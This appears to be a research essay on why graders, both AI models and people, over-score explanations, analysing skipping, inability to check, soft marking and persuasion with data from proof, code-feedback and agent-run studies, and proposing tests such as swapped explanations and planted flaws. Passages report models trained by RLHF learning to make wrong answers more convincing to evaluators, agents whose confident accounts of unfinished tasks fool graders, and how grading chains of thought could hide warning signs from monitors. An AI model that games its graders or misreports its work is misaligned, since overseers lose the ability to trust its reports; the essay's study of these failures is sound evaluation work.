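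Lack of ability is an unlikely cause of the inflated grades from GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-31B. In the same reply in which they passed nearly every explanation as correct, they could tell which explanations would work, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.92 respectively. They couldn't have done this from the case alone, because 202 of the 210 denials had some explanations that worked and some that didn't. They had to apply the rules to the facts each explanation cited. The correctness question seems to have been at fault, since it didn't cover what was missing from the explanations. A grader can therefore make good use of an explanation for one rating and little use of it for another, so a test of whether a grader reads explanations has to use the question that produces the grade.

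Qwen3.8-27B might have failed for a different reason. Its AUROC on the outcome question was 0.67, lower than the 0.75 from counting the facts an explanation cites. It may have been unable to work through several rules at once, misunderstood the question, or made little use of the explanation when giving that rating. It probably didn't ignore the explanations altogether, since it scored 0.84 on overall quality. A better question was not enough for this grader, and the ratings don't establish whether the remaining problem was its ability or its use of the text.

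The overall quality rating also benefited from coming just after the outcome question. Arunkumar V had GPT-6 Luna, but not the other two graders, rate 700 of the explanations again with only one question per request. Its AUROC on the outcome question was 0.97, practically the same as before, but on overall quality it fell from 0.94 to 0.89. That is still far above chance for a general request for a rating, of the kind many graders receive. The request was to rate how good the explanation was for the person who was denied, and this wording may have helped by hinting that the explanation should be useful to them.

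## The case that graders read but cannot check, or mark flaws too softly

A grader can read a whole explanation and still grade it too highly, because it can't check the argument or because it takes off too few marks for the flaws it finds. More reading would not help in either case. Unlike the claim that graders skip explanations, the claim that they mark too softly is supported by written assessments in which a grader names the decisive error and then awards most of the marks.

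### When a grader cannot follow the argument

A grader that can't follow an explanation inflates the grade only if it passes the explanation anyway. When the careful grader from the earlier example passes the 30% of explanations it can't follow, its pass rate is 75.5%, the same as with skipping. If it fails them instead, TPR drops to 0.665, TNR rises to 0.86 and the pass rate drops to 45.5%. Discrimination is 0.525 either way, because the grader has the same information in both cases.

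The instructions probably influence what a grader does when it can't follow an explanation. A grader that must point to an error before taking off marks can't take any off, while one that may award marks only for steps it has verified can't award any.

Jain and colleagues found that their 14 graders typically rejected fewer than a quarter of the invalid comments on student programs, and they think the task itself is hard. The grader gets the assignment, its test cases, the student's program and the comment. It has to work out what the student was trying to do, what the program does instead, and whether the comment is right about both the problem and the fix. A comment can identify the bug correctly and still suggest a fix that doesn't work.

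Human experts labeled all 5,973 comments from six of the models and judged only 453 invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at rejecting invalid comments, with a TNR of 53.5%, but it also had the lowest TPR, at 83.8%. Its discrimination was 0.37, compared with 0.21 for a grader with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%. On this mix of comments, Gemini's accuracy would be about 82% and the other grader's about 91%, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject the more informative grader.

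These rates alone don't prove that the graders lacked ability. If the careful grader skipped 72% of the comments, it would have a TPR of 0.99 and a TNR of 0.22, well within the range that Jain and colleagues report. Skipping that many is unlikely here, because the comments often concern specific lines of code and the graders apparently had to repeat each one beside its label. (Jain and colleagues used approximate text matching to line up the copies with the originals.) But a model can copy a comment without checking it.

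Of the 453 invalid comments, 91 referred to code that did not exist in the student's program, and these could help to separate the causes. To notice this flaw, a grader has to compare the comment with the program, but it doesn't need to understand the bug. A grader that passed most of these 91 would be making little use of the text, while one that caught them but missed the other 362 would more plausibly be reading the comments but unable to check them.

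In an older experiment, *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 13 graders, two of them simple text-matching programs, mark answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect. The answers were so short that the graders had almost nothing to skip. The graders also had a list of acceptable answers, and the task was clear enough that three people agreed with their own majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Many of the graders correctly accepted about the same number of right answers, but the less reliable ones correctly rejected far fewer wrong answers. These models are all obsolete, but they show that a grader can have a low TNR even when reading the whole answer takes little effort. The likely cause is limited ability combined with a habit of answering "correct" when in doubt.

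### Proofs graded with and without a correct solution

If graders over-score because they can't check the argument, giving them a correct solution to compare it with should reduce the over-scoring. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, using 435 proofs that three AI models wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts scored every proof from 0 to 7. Six automated graders also scored them with no added material, with a reference solution, with a marking scheme, or with both. The table shows how many points the graders' average was above or below the experts'.

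| Grader | Nothing added | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

All six graders gave grades that were too high when they had only the problem and the proof. Giving them the marking scheme lowered the grades much more than giving them the reference solution did. Oddly, graders with the marking scheme gave higher grades when they also had the reference solution.

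The order in which graders ranked the proofs is better evidence of their ability than their average score, which could fall simply because the added material made them stricter. Ma and colleagues measured ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a grader puts the proofs of a problem in the same order as the experts and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. DeepSeek-R1 had a τ of 0.10 with nothing added and 0.43 with both kinds of material, so on its own it could hardly tell better proofs from worse ones. For o3, τ rose only from 0.44 to 0.50, although its over-scoring disappeared. It seems that o3 could already rank the proofs almost as well without the material, and had mainly been giving too many points.

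Two things complicate this comparison. First, the experts used the same marking schemes, so part of the improvement comes from telling the grader which steps these experts would reward. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 newly generated schemes, its accuracy fell. Second, a list of steps to look for may make a grader use more of the proof, so DeepSeek-R1's improvement is compatible with it having made little use of the proofs before.

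It is harder to say whether graders do worse on problems they can't solve themselves. The weaker models over-scored most, and they presumably solve fewer of the problems. Even with both kinds of material, Gemini 2.5 Pro over-scored its own proofs by 1.42 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.45, and slightly under-scored o3's. Gemini may overlook the mistakes it tends to make. But o3 under-scored its own proofs, so models don't always over-score their own work. A more direct test would compare each grader's errors on problems it can and can't solve.

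### Leniency in the psychology of ratings

Psychologists studied generous grading long before automated graders existed, mostly in ratings of employees and soldiers. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, Thorndike (1920) examined how two large companies had rated their staff and found that the ratings of separate traits, such as intelligence, industry and reliability, were all highly correlated. He concluded that raters thought of a person as rather good or rather inferior in general, and that this impression influenced their judgment of each trait, which is now called the halo effect. A correct final answer could similarly raise a grade for reasoning, even if the grader has read the reasoning.

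Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, trace the idea of leniency to Kingsbury, who wrote about high and low raters in 1922. Kneeland seems to have introduced the word "lenient" in 1929, for people who "rate well above the midpoint of the scales used". In 1931, Ford added "severe" for raters who give mostly low ratings, and suggested a way to remove both tendencies from the ratings.

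Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles and found that, by the late 1970s, researchers were using the term in several incompatible ways. Some meant a rating higher than the person's behavior deserved, which nobody can establish without knowing what rating it deserved. The most popular method was to compare the average rating with the midpoint of the scale. This is easy to calculate, but it assumes that average performance belongs at the midpoint, and Saal and colleagues point out that employers select and train people to perform better than that.

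Other researchers used a statistical model with a separate term for each rater. In its simplest form, it is

grade = overall average + quality of the item + leniency of the rater + remainder

The remainder covers chance and the rater's reactions to particular items. A negative leniency term means the rater is severe. If several raters grade the same items, an analysis of variance can estimate these terms. Without such a model, candidates who happen to get a lenient rater have an unfair advantage.

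The estimates only compare raters with each other. If every rater gives one point too many, the extra point goes into the overall average and all the leniency terms are zero. A panel of automated graders that share the same bias, as most of those in the code feedback study did, would look fair by this method. Only a calibration set would reveal the shared bias.

The model also suggests that soft marking, unlike skipping, keeps the proofs in the right order. Suppose a grader takes off only half the marks that each flaw deserves, on a scale from 0 to 7. A proof worth 5 gets a 6 and a proof worth 3 gets a 5. The grades are too high and too close together, but the better proof still ranks first. A grader who skips a random 30% of the proofs gives some bad ones the default grade, which puts them ahead of better ones. A grader who can't check the proofs also gets the order wrong, so the order of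 the grades can distinguish soft marking from the other two causes but can't distinguish those two from each other.

When Ma and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to follow the marking scheme strictly, its average over-scoring fell from 0.63 to 0.32 points, but its τ also fell, from 0.53 to 0.48. The instruction seems to have changed only how strictly Gemini graded, since it lowered the grades without making Gemini any better at ranking the proofs.

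### Errors named and then forgiven

The most direct evidence of soft marking comes from Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*. They collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems and gave each answer to four automated graders, along with a reference solution and a step-by-step rubric. The graders had to analyze the student's steps before scoring. Mao and colleagues also had AI models write 224 answers to the same problems, and experts graded both sets. The table shows how often each automated grader differed from the expert by two points or more.

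| Grader | Students' answers | AI-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

People applying the same rubric did much better. When a second person graded 50 of the students' answers without seeing the first grade, 82% of the grades matched exactly and none differed by two points or more.

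The percentages in the table include grades that were too low as well as too high. Mao and colleagues sorted 64 of Gemini's large grading errors into types. In 26 cases, Gemini and the expert disagreed about how serious a mistake was, and Gemini often gave credit for later work that depended on the mistake. In another 20, the expert penalized gaps in logic more heavily than Gemini did. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or an unusual layout.

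In one example, a student had to simplify a trigonometric function and then prove several things about it. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. The expert gave the answer 2 out of 14. Gemini marked the mistake as a major error but gave the answer 11, because the later steps were reasonable for the wrong function. It also wrote that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one on the interval in question.

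Another student had to show when a sequence was geometric but checked only its first three terms, and later left the first term out of a sum. Gemini found both errors but took off only one point in the first part of the problem and three in the second. It gave the solution 10 out of 14, while the expert gave it 5.

Gemini couldn't have named these errors without using the students' answers, so skipping them can't explain the grades. It found the flaws but deducted fewer marks for them than the expert did. Giving credit for sound work after an early mistake is a familiar practice in exams, and some teachers would grade as Gemini did. The teachers who excused the struck-out sixes in 16/64 made a similar choice. Gemini's grades were too high by this rubric as these experts applied it.

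The other two examples are less clear. In one, a student wrote a few lines of an incomplete derivation and left the second part blank. Gemini took the fragment for a valid alternative method and gave it 7 out of 14, where the expert gave 1. That looks more like a failure to check the argument. In the other, a student stated the side lengths of a triangle without working them out. Gemini noticed the missing algebra, assumed the student had done it, and gave full marks where the expert gave 9. Mao and colleagues chose all four examples to illustrate over-scoring, so they can't be used to estimate how often graders forgive an error they have named.

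When Mao and colleagues told Gemini to verify the answer before scoring it, the share of large errors rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. This counts against the idea that graders skip the text, because closer attention should then have improved the grades.

Soft marking doesn't explain everything either. When the prompt included two graded answers to the same problem, Gemini and Qwen matched the expert's exact grade less than 40% of the time, about as often as without examples. The examples should have helped if Gemini had only misunderstood how strict to be. After the researchers rewrote the answers in a standard format, 89% of Gemini's large errors in a set of 72 remained large, so untidy writing was not the main problem.

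Mao and colleagues suspect that the students' reasoning is too unfamiliar for the graders to assess reliably. They used a small language model to measure how predictable each step was. On average, the most likely word or symbol in the next step had a probability of 0.11 in students' errors and 0.33 in AI errors. This difference fits the graders' better results on AI-written answers. Those answers are also closer to the explanations developers usually need to grade, but the models that wrote them were mostly small and old, and newer ones may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

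### Teachers correcting a proposed grade

People may also mark too softly because someone else has already suggested a grade. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to grade a student's exercise that came with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The teachers had a list of which of the five answers were right. In one version, four were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. In the other, one was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was too lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher either that a colleague had proposed the 5 or that an AI system had.

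A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off the fair grade. The table shows how far off the teachers' own grades were on average.

| | Proposed by a colleague | Proposed by an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Fair grade 8 (proposal too harsh) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Fair grade 2 (proposal too lenient) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. Goulas and colleagues put it at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, while the unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. Teachers were less willing to correct a grade that was too low when they thought an AI system had given it, but the AI label made no measurable difference when the grade was too high.

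Working out the fair grade required no knowledge of the subject, so inability is an unlikely cause of these errors. Soft marking fits the larger errors in the second row, where teachers may have been reluctant to give a student only 2 out of 10. But inattention could produce the same pattern. The teachers had given an earlier sample exercise about 6.6 on average, so anyone who skimmed the list and gave a typical grade would be much further from 2 than from 8. The incentive to read closely was also small, a €0.50 charity donation for each completed survey.

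The effect of the AI label is harder to attribute to skimming, unless teachers looked less closely at the work when they thought an AI had graded it. Goulas and colleagues suggest that the teachers who accepted a harsh AI grade thought the AI was competent. The evidence for this is weak, since teachers rated the source's ability only after giving their own grade. On average, teachers rated the human colleague as more able in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with greater trust in the AI.

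### Errors in the other direction

Graders that read the explanation can also be too harsh. ProofGrader, the best grader that Ma and colleagues built, gives o3 the reference solution and the marking scheme and combines the results of several runs. It gave too much credit in 10.8% of cases and too little in 12.2%, apparently out of all the proofs.

Ma and colleagues inspected 50 of the proofs that ProofGrader had scored inaccurately. It tended to over-score proofs that resembled the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as small gaps in justification. This was soft marking only if it understood the errors; otherwise, it was unable to judge them. When it under-scored, it often penalized an early slip in an otherwise correct proof, took off marks twice for the same flaw, or demanded unnecessary detail.

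Even in the code feedback study, where nearly all the graders were too agreeable, the largest error was an underestimate. One grader's verdicts implied that 75.2% of the comments from the model Qwen Coder Plus were valid, while the experts' figure was 92.8%. In the trivia experiment, the most reliable graders wrongly rejected more answers than they wrongly accepted. That may partly reflect how many of the answers were right, because a grader has more chances to reject a right answer when most answers are right.

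Some graders score weaker work too high and stronger work too low. *Can AI Grade Like a Human?*, a study of university coursework, describes an AI grader that did this, with an average inflation of about 3 points. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern when o3 had no added material. On average, it gave an extra 1.7 points to proofs that the experts had scored from 0 to 2. Proofs that the experts had scored from 5 to 7 got 0.8 points less than when o3 had both kinds of material. Some of this is unavoidable, because a grader can't score a very bad proof below 0 or a perfect one above 7.

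Whether a grader like this inflates the average depends on what it is grading. Suppose it moves every grade a fraction s of the way towards some middle grade m. The average grade then changes by

s · (m − average deserved grade)

With s = 0.3 and m = 4, a model that deserves an average of 2 gets 2.6, while one that deserves 5 gets 4.7, so the gap between them shrinks from 3 points to 2.1. Most of the proofs Ma and colleagues collected were poor, since even the best models scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems. The same graders would probably have looked less lenient on a set of mostly sound proofs.

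## The case that reading the explanation is what raises the grade

A grader who reads the explanation may be more generous than one who only checks the result. A model's explanation is normally a case for its answer, and it can be fluent even when the answer is wrong. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) found that only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions to competition problems included an admission that the model couldn't solve the problem. A grader who can judge writing more easily than mathematics may pass some of the other incorrect solutions because they read well. Making this grader read more could raise the grade further.

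Reading an explanation can raise its grade only if the grader wouldn't have passed it without reading it, so the effect depends on d, the probability that an unread explanation passes. When the grader can see that the final answer is correct, d may be close to 1, and reading can then only lower the grade, as it did for the teachers who saw the working for 16/64. d may be closer to a half when the grader can't tell whether the answer is right, so reading the explanation could persuade the grader to pass it.

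### What graders of computer-using agents rely on

The best evidence about automated graders comes from OSReward, Sun and colleagues' benchmark of agent runs. They had 27 models judge whether each run succeeded. Each grader received the task, the last five screenshots and a text record of the agent's reasoning and actions at every step.

Across all graders, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes three to one. For the strongest graders, the ratio was about two to one. Part of this imbalance arises because more runs failed (579) than succeeded (440), but even allowing for that, graders were about 2.3 times as likely to accept a failure as to reject a success. In two-thirds of all errors, the grader accepted an unfinished task. In one example, the task required the agent to run a particular command. The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's account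 made the run look complete.

To see what the verdicts depended on, Sun and colleagues changed one part of the input at a time and had twelve of the graders judge the runs again.

| Change to the input | Change in accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different choice of screenshots | less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Agent's reasoning removed, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| All of the agent's text removed | −7.2 points | 22.7% |

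When graders judged the same input again with some randomness in their output, 6–9% of verdicts changed by chance, so the choice of screenshots made no clear difference, while removing the text clearly did. Sun and colleagues conclude that graders rely more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, and that this is why a confident claim of success fools them.

The experiment is good evidence that graders use the text, but weaker evidence that the text makes them lenient. Accuracy fell without the text, so on balance the text helped. If the text made graders lenient, they should catch more failures without it, but neither column of the table measures that. Much of the effect also came from the record of actions, which is closer to a log than an argument (although it includes the step in which an agent declares the task done). The graders also always kept at least one screenshot,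 so the experiment compares removing all of the text with removing only some of the images.

Graders may also accept failed runs because they can't check them. Five screenshots show little of the early steps of a long run. On OSWorld, an older benchmark, graders wrongly accepted 20% of failures in shorter runs and 37% in runs of more than 16 steps, and Sun and colleagues attribute this to the missing screenshots. The graders' prompt did include a warning that the record might contain false claims of success.

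Reading an agent's account doesn't have to lead to a high grade. Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on about 97,000 judgments and then on a smaller set made up mostly of failed runs that looked successful. The share of failures it caught rose from 59.9% to 86.0%, while the share of successes it accepted fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. Its discrimination increased from 0.59 to 0.73, though it still received the agent's text.

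### What explanations do to people's judgment

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with ChatGPT in which 80 online workers judged whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. The table shows how accurate three of the groups were when ChatGPT's verdict on the claim was right and when it was wrong.

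| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Claim and ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so its explanations raised people's overall accuracy from 59% to 74%. But when it was wrong, people would have done better without the explanation. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

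However, the people who saw only the claim never learned ChatGPT's verdict, so the drop from 49% to 35% could come from the verdict rather than the explanation. To separate these effects, an experiment has to show everyone the verdict but only some people the explanation.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did this with high-school graduates and exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each group had 25 people. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the accuracy Palod and colleagues report.

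| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.08 |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.17 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.21 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.12 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 0.21 |

Showing people an argument for the answer raised the share of answers they accepted from 57.3% to 66.0%, so explanations can raise the grade. But most of the increase was on right answers, where a higher grade isn't inflation. Palod and colleagues call these explanations persuasive but not informative, which seems too harsh, since people who saw the argument were somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 53% with the answer alone to 58% with the argument, but this rise is based on about 100 judgments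 per group and could be chance. Arguments on both sides were the only addition that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers below 53%, though this difference is also small for groups of this size.

Other recent experiments disagree about whether explanations help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI's predictions more when they saw explanations, but their decisions were no more accurate on average. They also took longer to decide when given persuasive explanations, which suggests they weren't skipping the explanations.

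*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the opposite for questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers when they saw an explanation and 62.5% when they saw only its prediction. They also recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers with an explanation, up from 27.5% without one. Explanations may have helped because an LSAT question contains most of what a reader needs to check the reasoning.

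If so, a persuasive explanation is most dangerous when readers have nothing to compare it with. The Wikipedia passages in the ChatGPT experiment fit this pattern. So does a study by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026), in which sources helped people reject wrong answers. But people have to look at the sources, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few do.

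### When the inflated grade becomes a reward

Persuasion matters more when developers train a model on the grades. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's ratings of a model's output, build an automatic reward that imitates those ratings, and train the model to increase that reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

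Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They tried two rewards for the questions, one based on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. The reward for the programs imitated the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. People then judged output from before and after training, with 3 minutes for each question and 10 minutes for each program. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct, or 1 − TNR.

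| Task and reward | False positives before | False positives after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The false positive rate increased by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 points in the last, while the models hardly became more accurate. The comparison covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to the model failing different problems after training.

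Less careful evaluation doesn't explain the higher grades either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. They may still have lacked the time to check the answers properly. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read. The trained model probably benefited from both its persuasive output and the evaluators' lack of time to verify it.

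Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem was the flawed reward rather than training itself. The models were small and are now obsolete, but the 2026 experiment with medical questions had a similar result. The score from the grader used in training kept rising while the score from a stronger grader fell.

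The earlier formula for the pass rate explains why training can go this way. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, the average reward is the pass rate. A model can raise it by producing more sound explanations or by making its flawed ones more convincing. If x is the share of explanations that are sound, each percentage point added to x raises the average reward by J points, and each percentage point added to the share of flawed explanations that pass raises it by 1 − x points.

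The careful grader from the earlier example has a J of 0.75. If 60% of the model's explanations are sound, a point of soundness is worth 0.75 and a point of persuasion only 0.40. If just 20% are sound, a point of persuasion is worth 0.80, slightly more than a point of soundness. Persuasion may also be easier to learn. As the model becomes more persuasive, TNR falls, which lowers J and further reduces the reward for sound explanations.

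Skipping explanations weakens the training signal about them but doesn't change the balance between soundness and persuasion. If a grader skips a random share u of the explanations and passes them, the values of soundness and persuasion both shrink by the factor 1 − u. A grader who never reads the explanations can teach the model neither to write persuasively nor to reason soundly.

A developer may not notice that a model has become more persuasive instead of more accurate. Developers usually guard against this by checking a few outputs by hand, but Wen and colleagues point out that the same outputs can mislead developers too.

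### What grading only the answer costs

If explanations can mislead graders, a developer might prefer to grade only the final answer. A persuasive explanation then can't raise the grade, but every right answer passes, however bad the reasoning. Among right answers, such a grader has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it has no discrimination between good and bad reasoning.

The Open Proof Corpus gives an idea of how much grades are inflated when graders check only the final answer. It contains 5,062 proofs by AI models, which 13 experienced olympiad contestants judged correct or incorrect. For 112 of its problems, which have a final answer, Dekoninck and colleagues collected solutions with the right answer and had the judges check the proofs. The models o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer accuracy, so someone who graded only the answers would have thought them about equally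 good. When the proof also had to be correct, Gemini's accuracy fell by only 8%, but o3's fell by almost 30%, and only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

The judges could make mistakes too. Two of them graded about 10% of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4%. If each judge errs with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

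(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p ≈ 5%, far too low to account for o3's loss. However, most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, and a persuasive proof could make both judges overlook the same error. The share of sound proofs may therefore be a little lower than the corpus suggests.

Automated graders that read the proofs varied widely in accuracy. On a test set of 292 proofs, 36% of which were correct, GPT-5 was right 89.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 61.4% of the time. Failing every proof unread would have been right 64% of the time, so reading clearly helped GPT-5, but GPT-4.1 would have done better without it. Three of the four models that judged both their own and other models' proofs were less accurate on their own.

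Newer models write much better proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks*, from the same research group, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. A panel of models helped grade the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. On olympiad problems, a right answer from a leading model is probably much better evidence of sound reasoning than it was in 2025. But the contest has only six problems, none of which are in the corpus, so the score does not directly measure the gap between answers and proofs.

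In harder mathematics, someone still has to read the proof. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, models frequently claim to prove false statements based on research papers. In *QEDBENCH*, where experts graded university-level proofs by slightly older models, average scores in analysis were often around 0.88 out of 1, but a smaller share of proofs reached the 0.9 needed for a strict pass. A model can therefore write many proofs that are nearly correct but contain a gap.

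### Explanations and private chains of thought

Many models also write a chain of thought, the working text they produce before answering, which can look much like an explanation. A submitted explanation is part of the work and the grade should cover it, whereas a chain of thought is useful to developers as evidence of how the model is reasoning, including any signs that it intends to do something harmful.

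Some developers keep the chain of thought from graders during training because, if it affects the grade, the model may learn to leave out whatever would lower its reward, and people who monitor the chain of thought would miss warning signs. They withhold it to keep it informative, not to save graders' time or protect them from persuasion. Withholding it doesn't increase the share of text counted as unread, because the grade was never meant to cover the chain of thought.

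Developers have broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses a case at OpenAI in which graders saw several models' chains of thought during part of training. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs for one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made a similar mistake with three models, including Opus 4.6, and exposed the chain of thought in 8% of training episodes.

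OpenAI found that showing graders the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on their grades. Redwood Research largely accepts OpenAI's conclusion that the damage was probably small, but argues that the test could have missed a weak effect. Grades given with and without the chain of thought differed about as often as grades given under slightly different prompts. Over a long training process, even an effect too small to detect this way could change what a model writes in its chain of thought.

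Redwood Research points out that training on a model's outputs can also change its chain of thought. Rewarding a model for persuasive explanations could therefore affect its private reasoning, even if no grader sees it.

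## Tests that show whether the explanation was read

An investigator can test how a grader uses explanations by altering some of them and checking whether the grades change. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for inspecting automated graders, specifies three things for each kind of edit: the items it applies to, the change it should cause in the verdict, if any, and a way to confirm that the edit is valid. Writing these down beforehand is good practice with human graders too, because a surprising result is easy to explain away afterwards.

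Grades also vary by chance, as the verdicts in OSReward did, so some unaltered explanations need a second grade for comparison. People remember what they have graded, so the original and the altered version should go to different graders.

### Removing the explanation

The simplest test is to delete the explanation, leave everything else in place and grade the item again. As before, d is the probability that an unread explanation passes. Let r be the pass rate among explanations that the grader reads. With the text in place, the pass rate is u · d + (1 − u) · r. Without it, the pass rate should be d, so the text changes the pass rate by

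(1 − u) · (r − d)

If this is zero, the grader may be skipping everything (u = 1), or reading may raise as many grades as it lowers (r = d). Counting the individual grades that change helps separate these cases, as it did when Sun and colleagues removed the agents' text.

The removal test also tests for persuasion. If flawed explanations pass more often with their text than without it, persuasion is probably the cause. The answer for 16/64 passed less often with its invalid working than without it.

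A missing explanation is easy to notice, and a grader may fail an item for lacking one even if they would have skipped the explanation had it been there. When the task is a proof with no separate answer, removing the text leaves nothing to grade.

Changing the tone of the explanation avoids both problems. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite explanations to sound more or less assertive while keeping the evidence and approximate length the same. People rated how assertive the explanations sounded and noticed the difference. They did not rate whether the explanations were right, but the same rewriting could test for persuasion. If graders pass the confident version of a flawed explanation more often than the hesitant one, the wording is raising the grade. Graders who read neither version would pass both at the same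 rate.

### Swapping the explanation or planting a flaw

To make a swapped explanation, the investigator keeps the final answer but replaces the explanation with one from a different problem. The replacement has a similar length and layout, so the grader can't notice the swap without reading it. Someone who can't follow a proof about prime numbers can still see that it doesn't answer a question about triangles, so passing a swapped explanation is evidence that the grader skipped it rather than lacked the ability to judge it. A grader who does read it may still pass it if they think only the answer counts, as some of the teachers did, so the instructions have to state that the grade covers the explanation.

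A planted flaw is a harder test because the grader has to read the explanation, notice the error and take off enough marks for it. If the flawed response still passes, any of these steps could have failed. To test whether the grader uses the explanation, the investigator should put the flaw in the reasoning and keep the final answer right, for example by making a proof divide by a quantity that might be zero.

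*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tests graders of answers based on retrieved documents, has a language model change one fact in the documents. The change must alter what a faithful answer would say, every rewritten passage must agree with the new fact, and no trace of the old fact may remain. Similar rules make sense for flaws planted in explanations. If someone changes a 6 to an 8 in one line of a calculation but the next line still uses the 6, a grader can spot the mismatch without understanding the method. And if the change doesn't affect the argument, a grader who passes the explanation has done nothing wrong.

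A person also has to check that the flaw is there. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024), an early study of planted flaws, found that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes described the error it was supposed to insert but left the answer unchanged.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an investigator mixes 80 altered explanations, all with correct final answers, into a large batch for ten human graders. Each grader gets four swapped explanations and four with a subtle planted flaw. The graders pass 12 of the 40 swapped explanations and 22 of the 40 flawed ones.

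If graders who read an explanation always notice a swap, and unread explanations always pass, then the share of swapped explanations that pass estimates the unread share u. Here u is about 12/40, or 30%. The 95% interval is wide, from 18% to 45%, because there are only 40 items.

An explanation with a planted flaw passes if the grader skips it or reads it and misses the flaw. If m is the share of flaws that readers miss,

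pass rate = u + (1 − u) · m

0.55 = 0.30 + 0.70m

which gives m ≈ 0.36. Readers miss about 36% of the flaws, although a rough 95% interval for this estimate runs from 10% to 60%. Of the 22 flawed explanations that pass, about 12 pass because of skipping and 10 because a reader missed the flaw. If the graders read everything and missed flaws at the same rate, about 14 would still pass, so making them read would solve only part of the problem.

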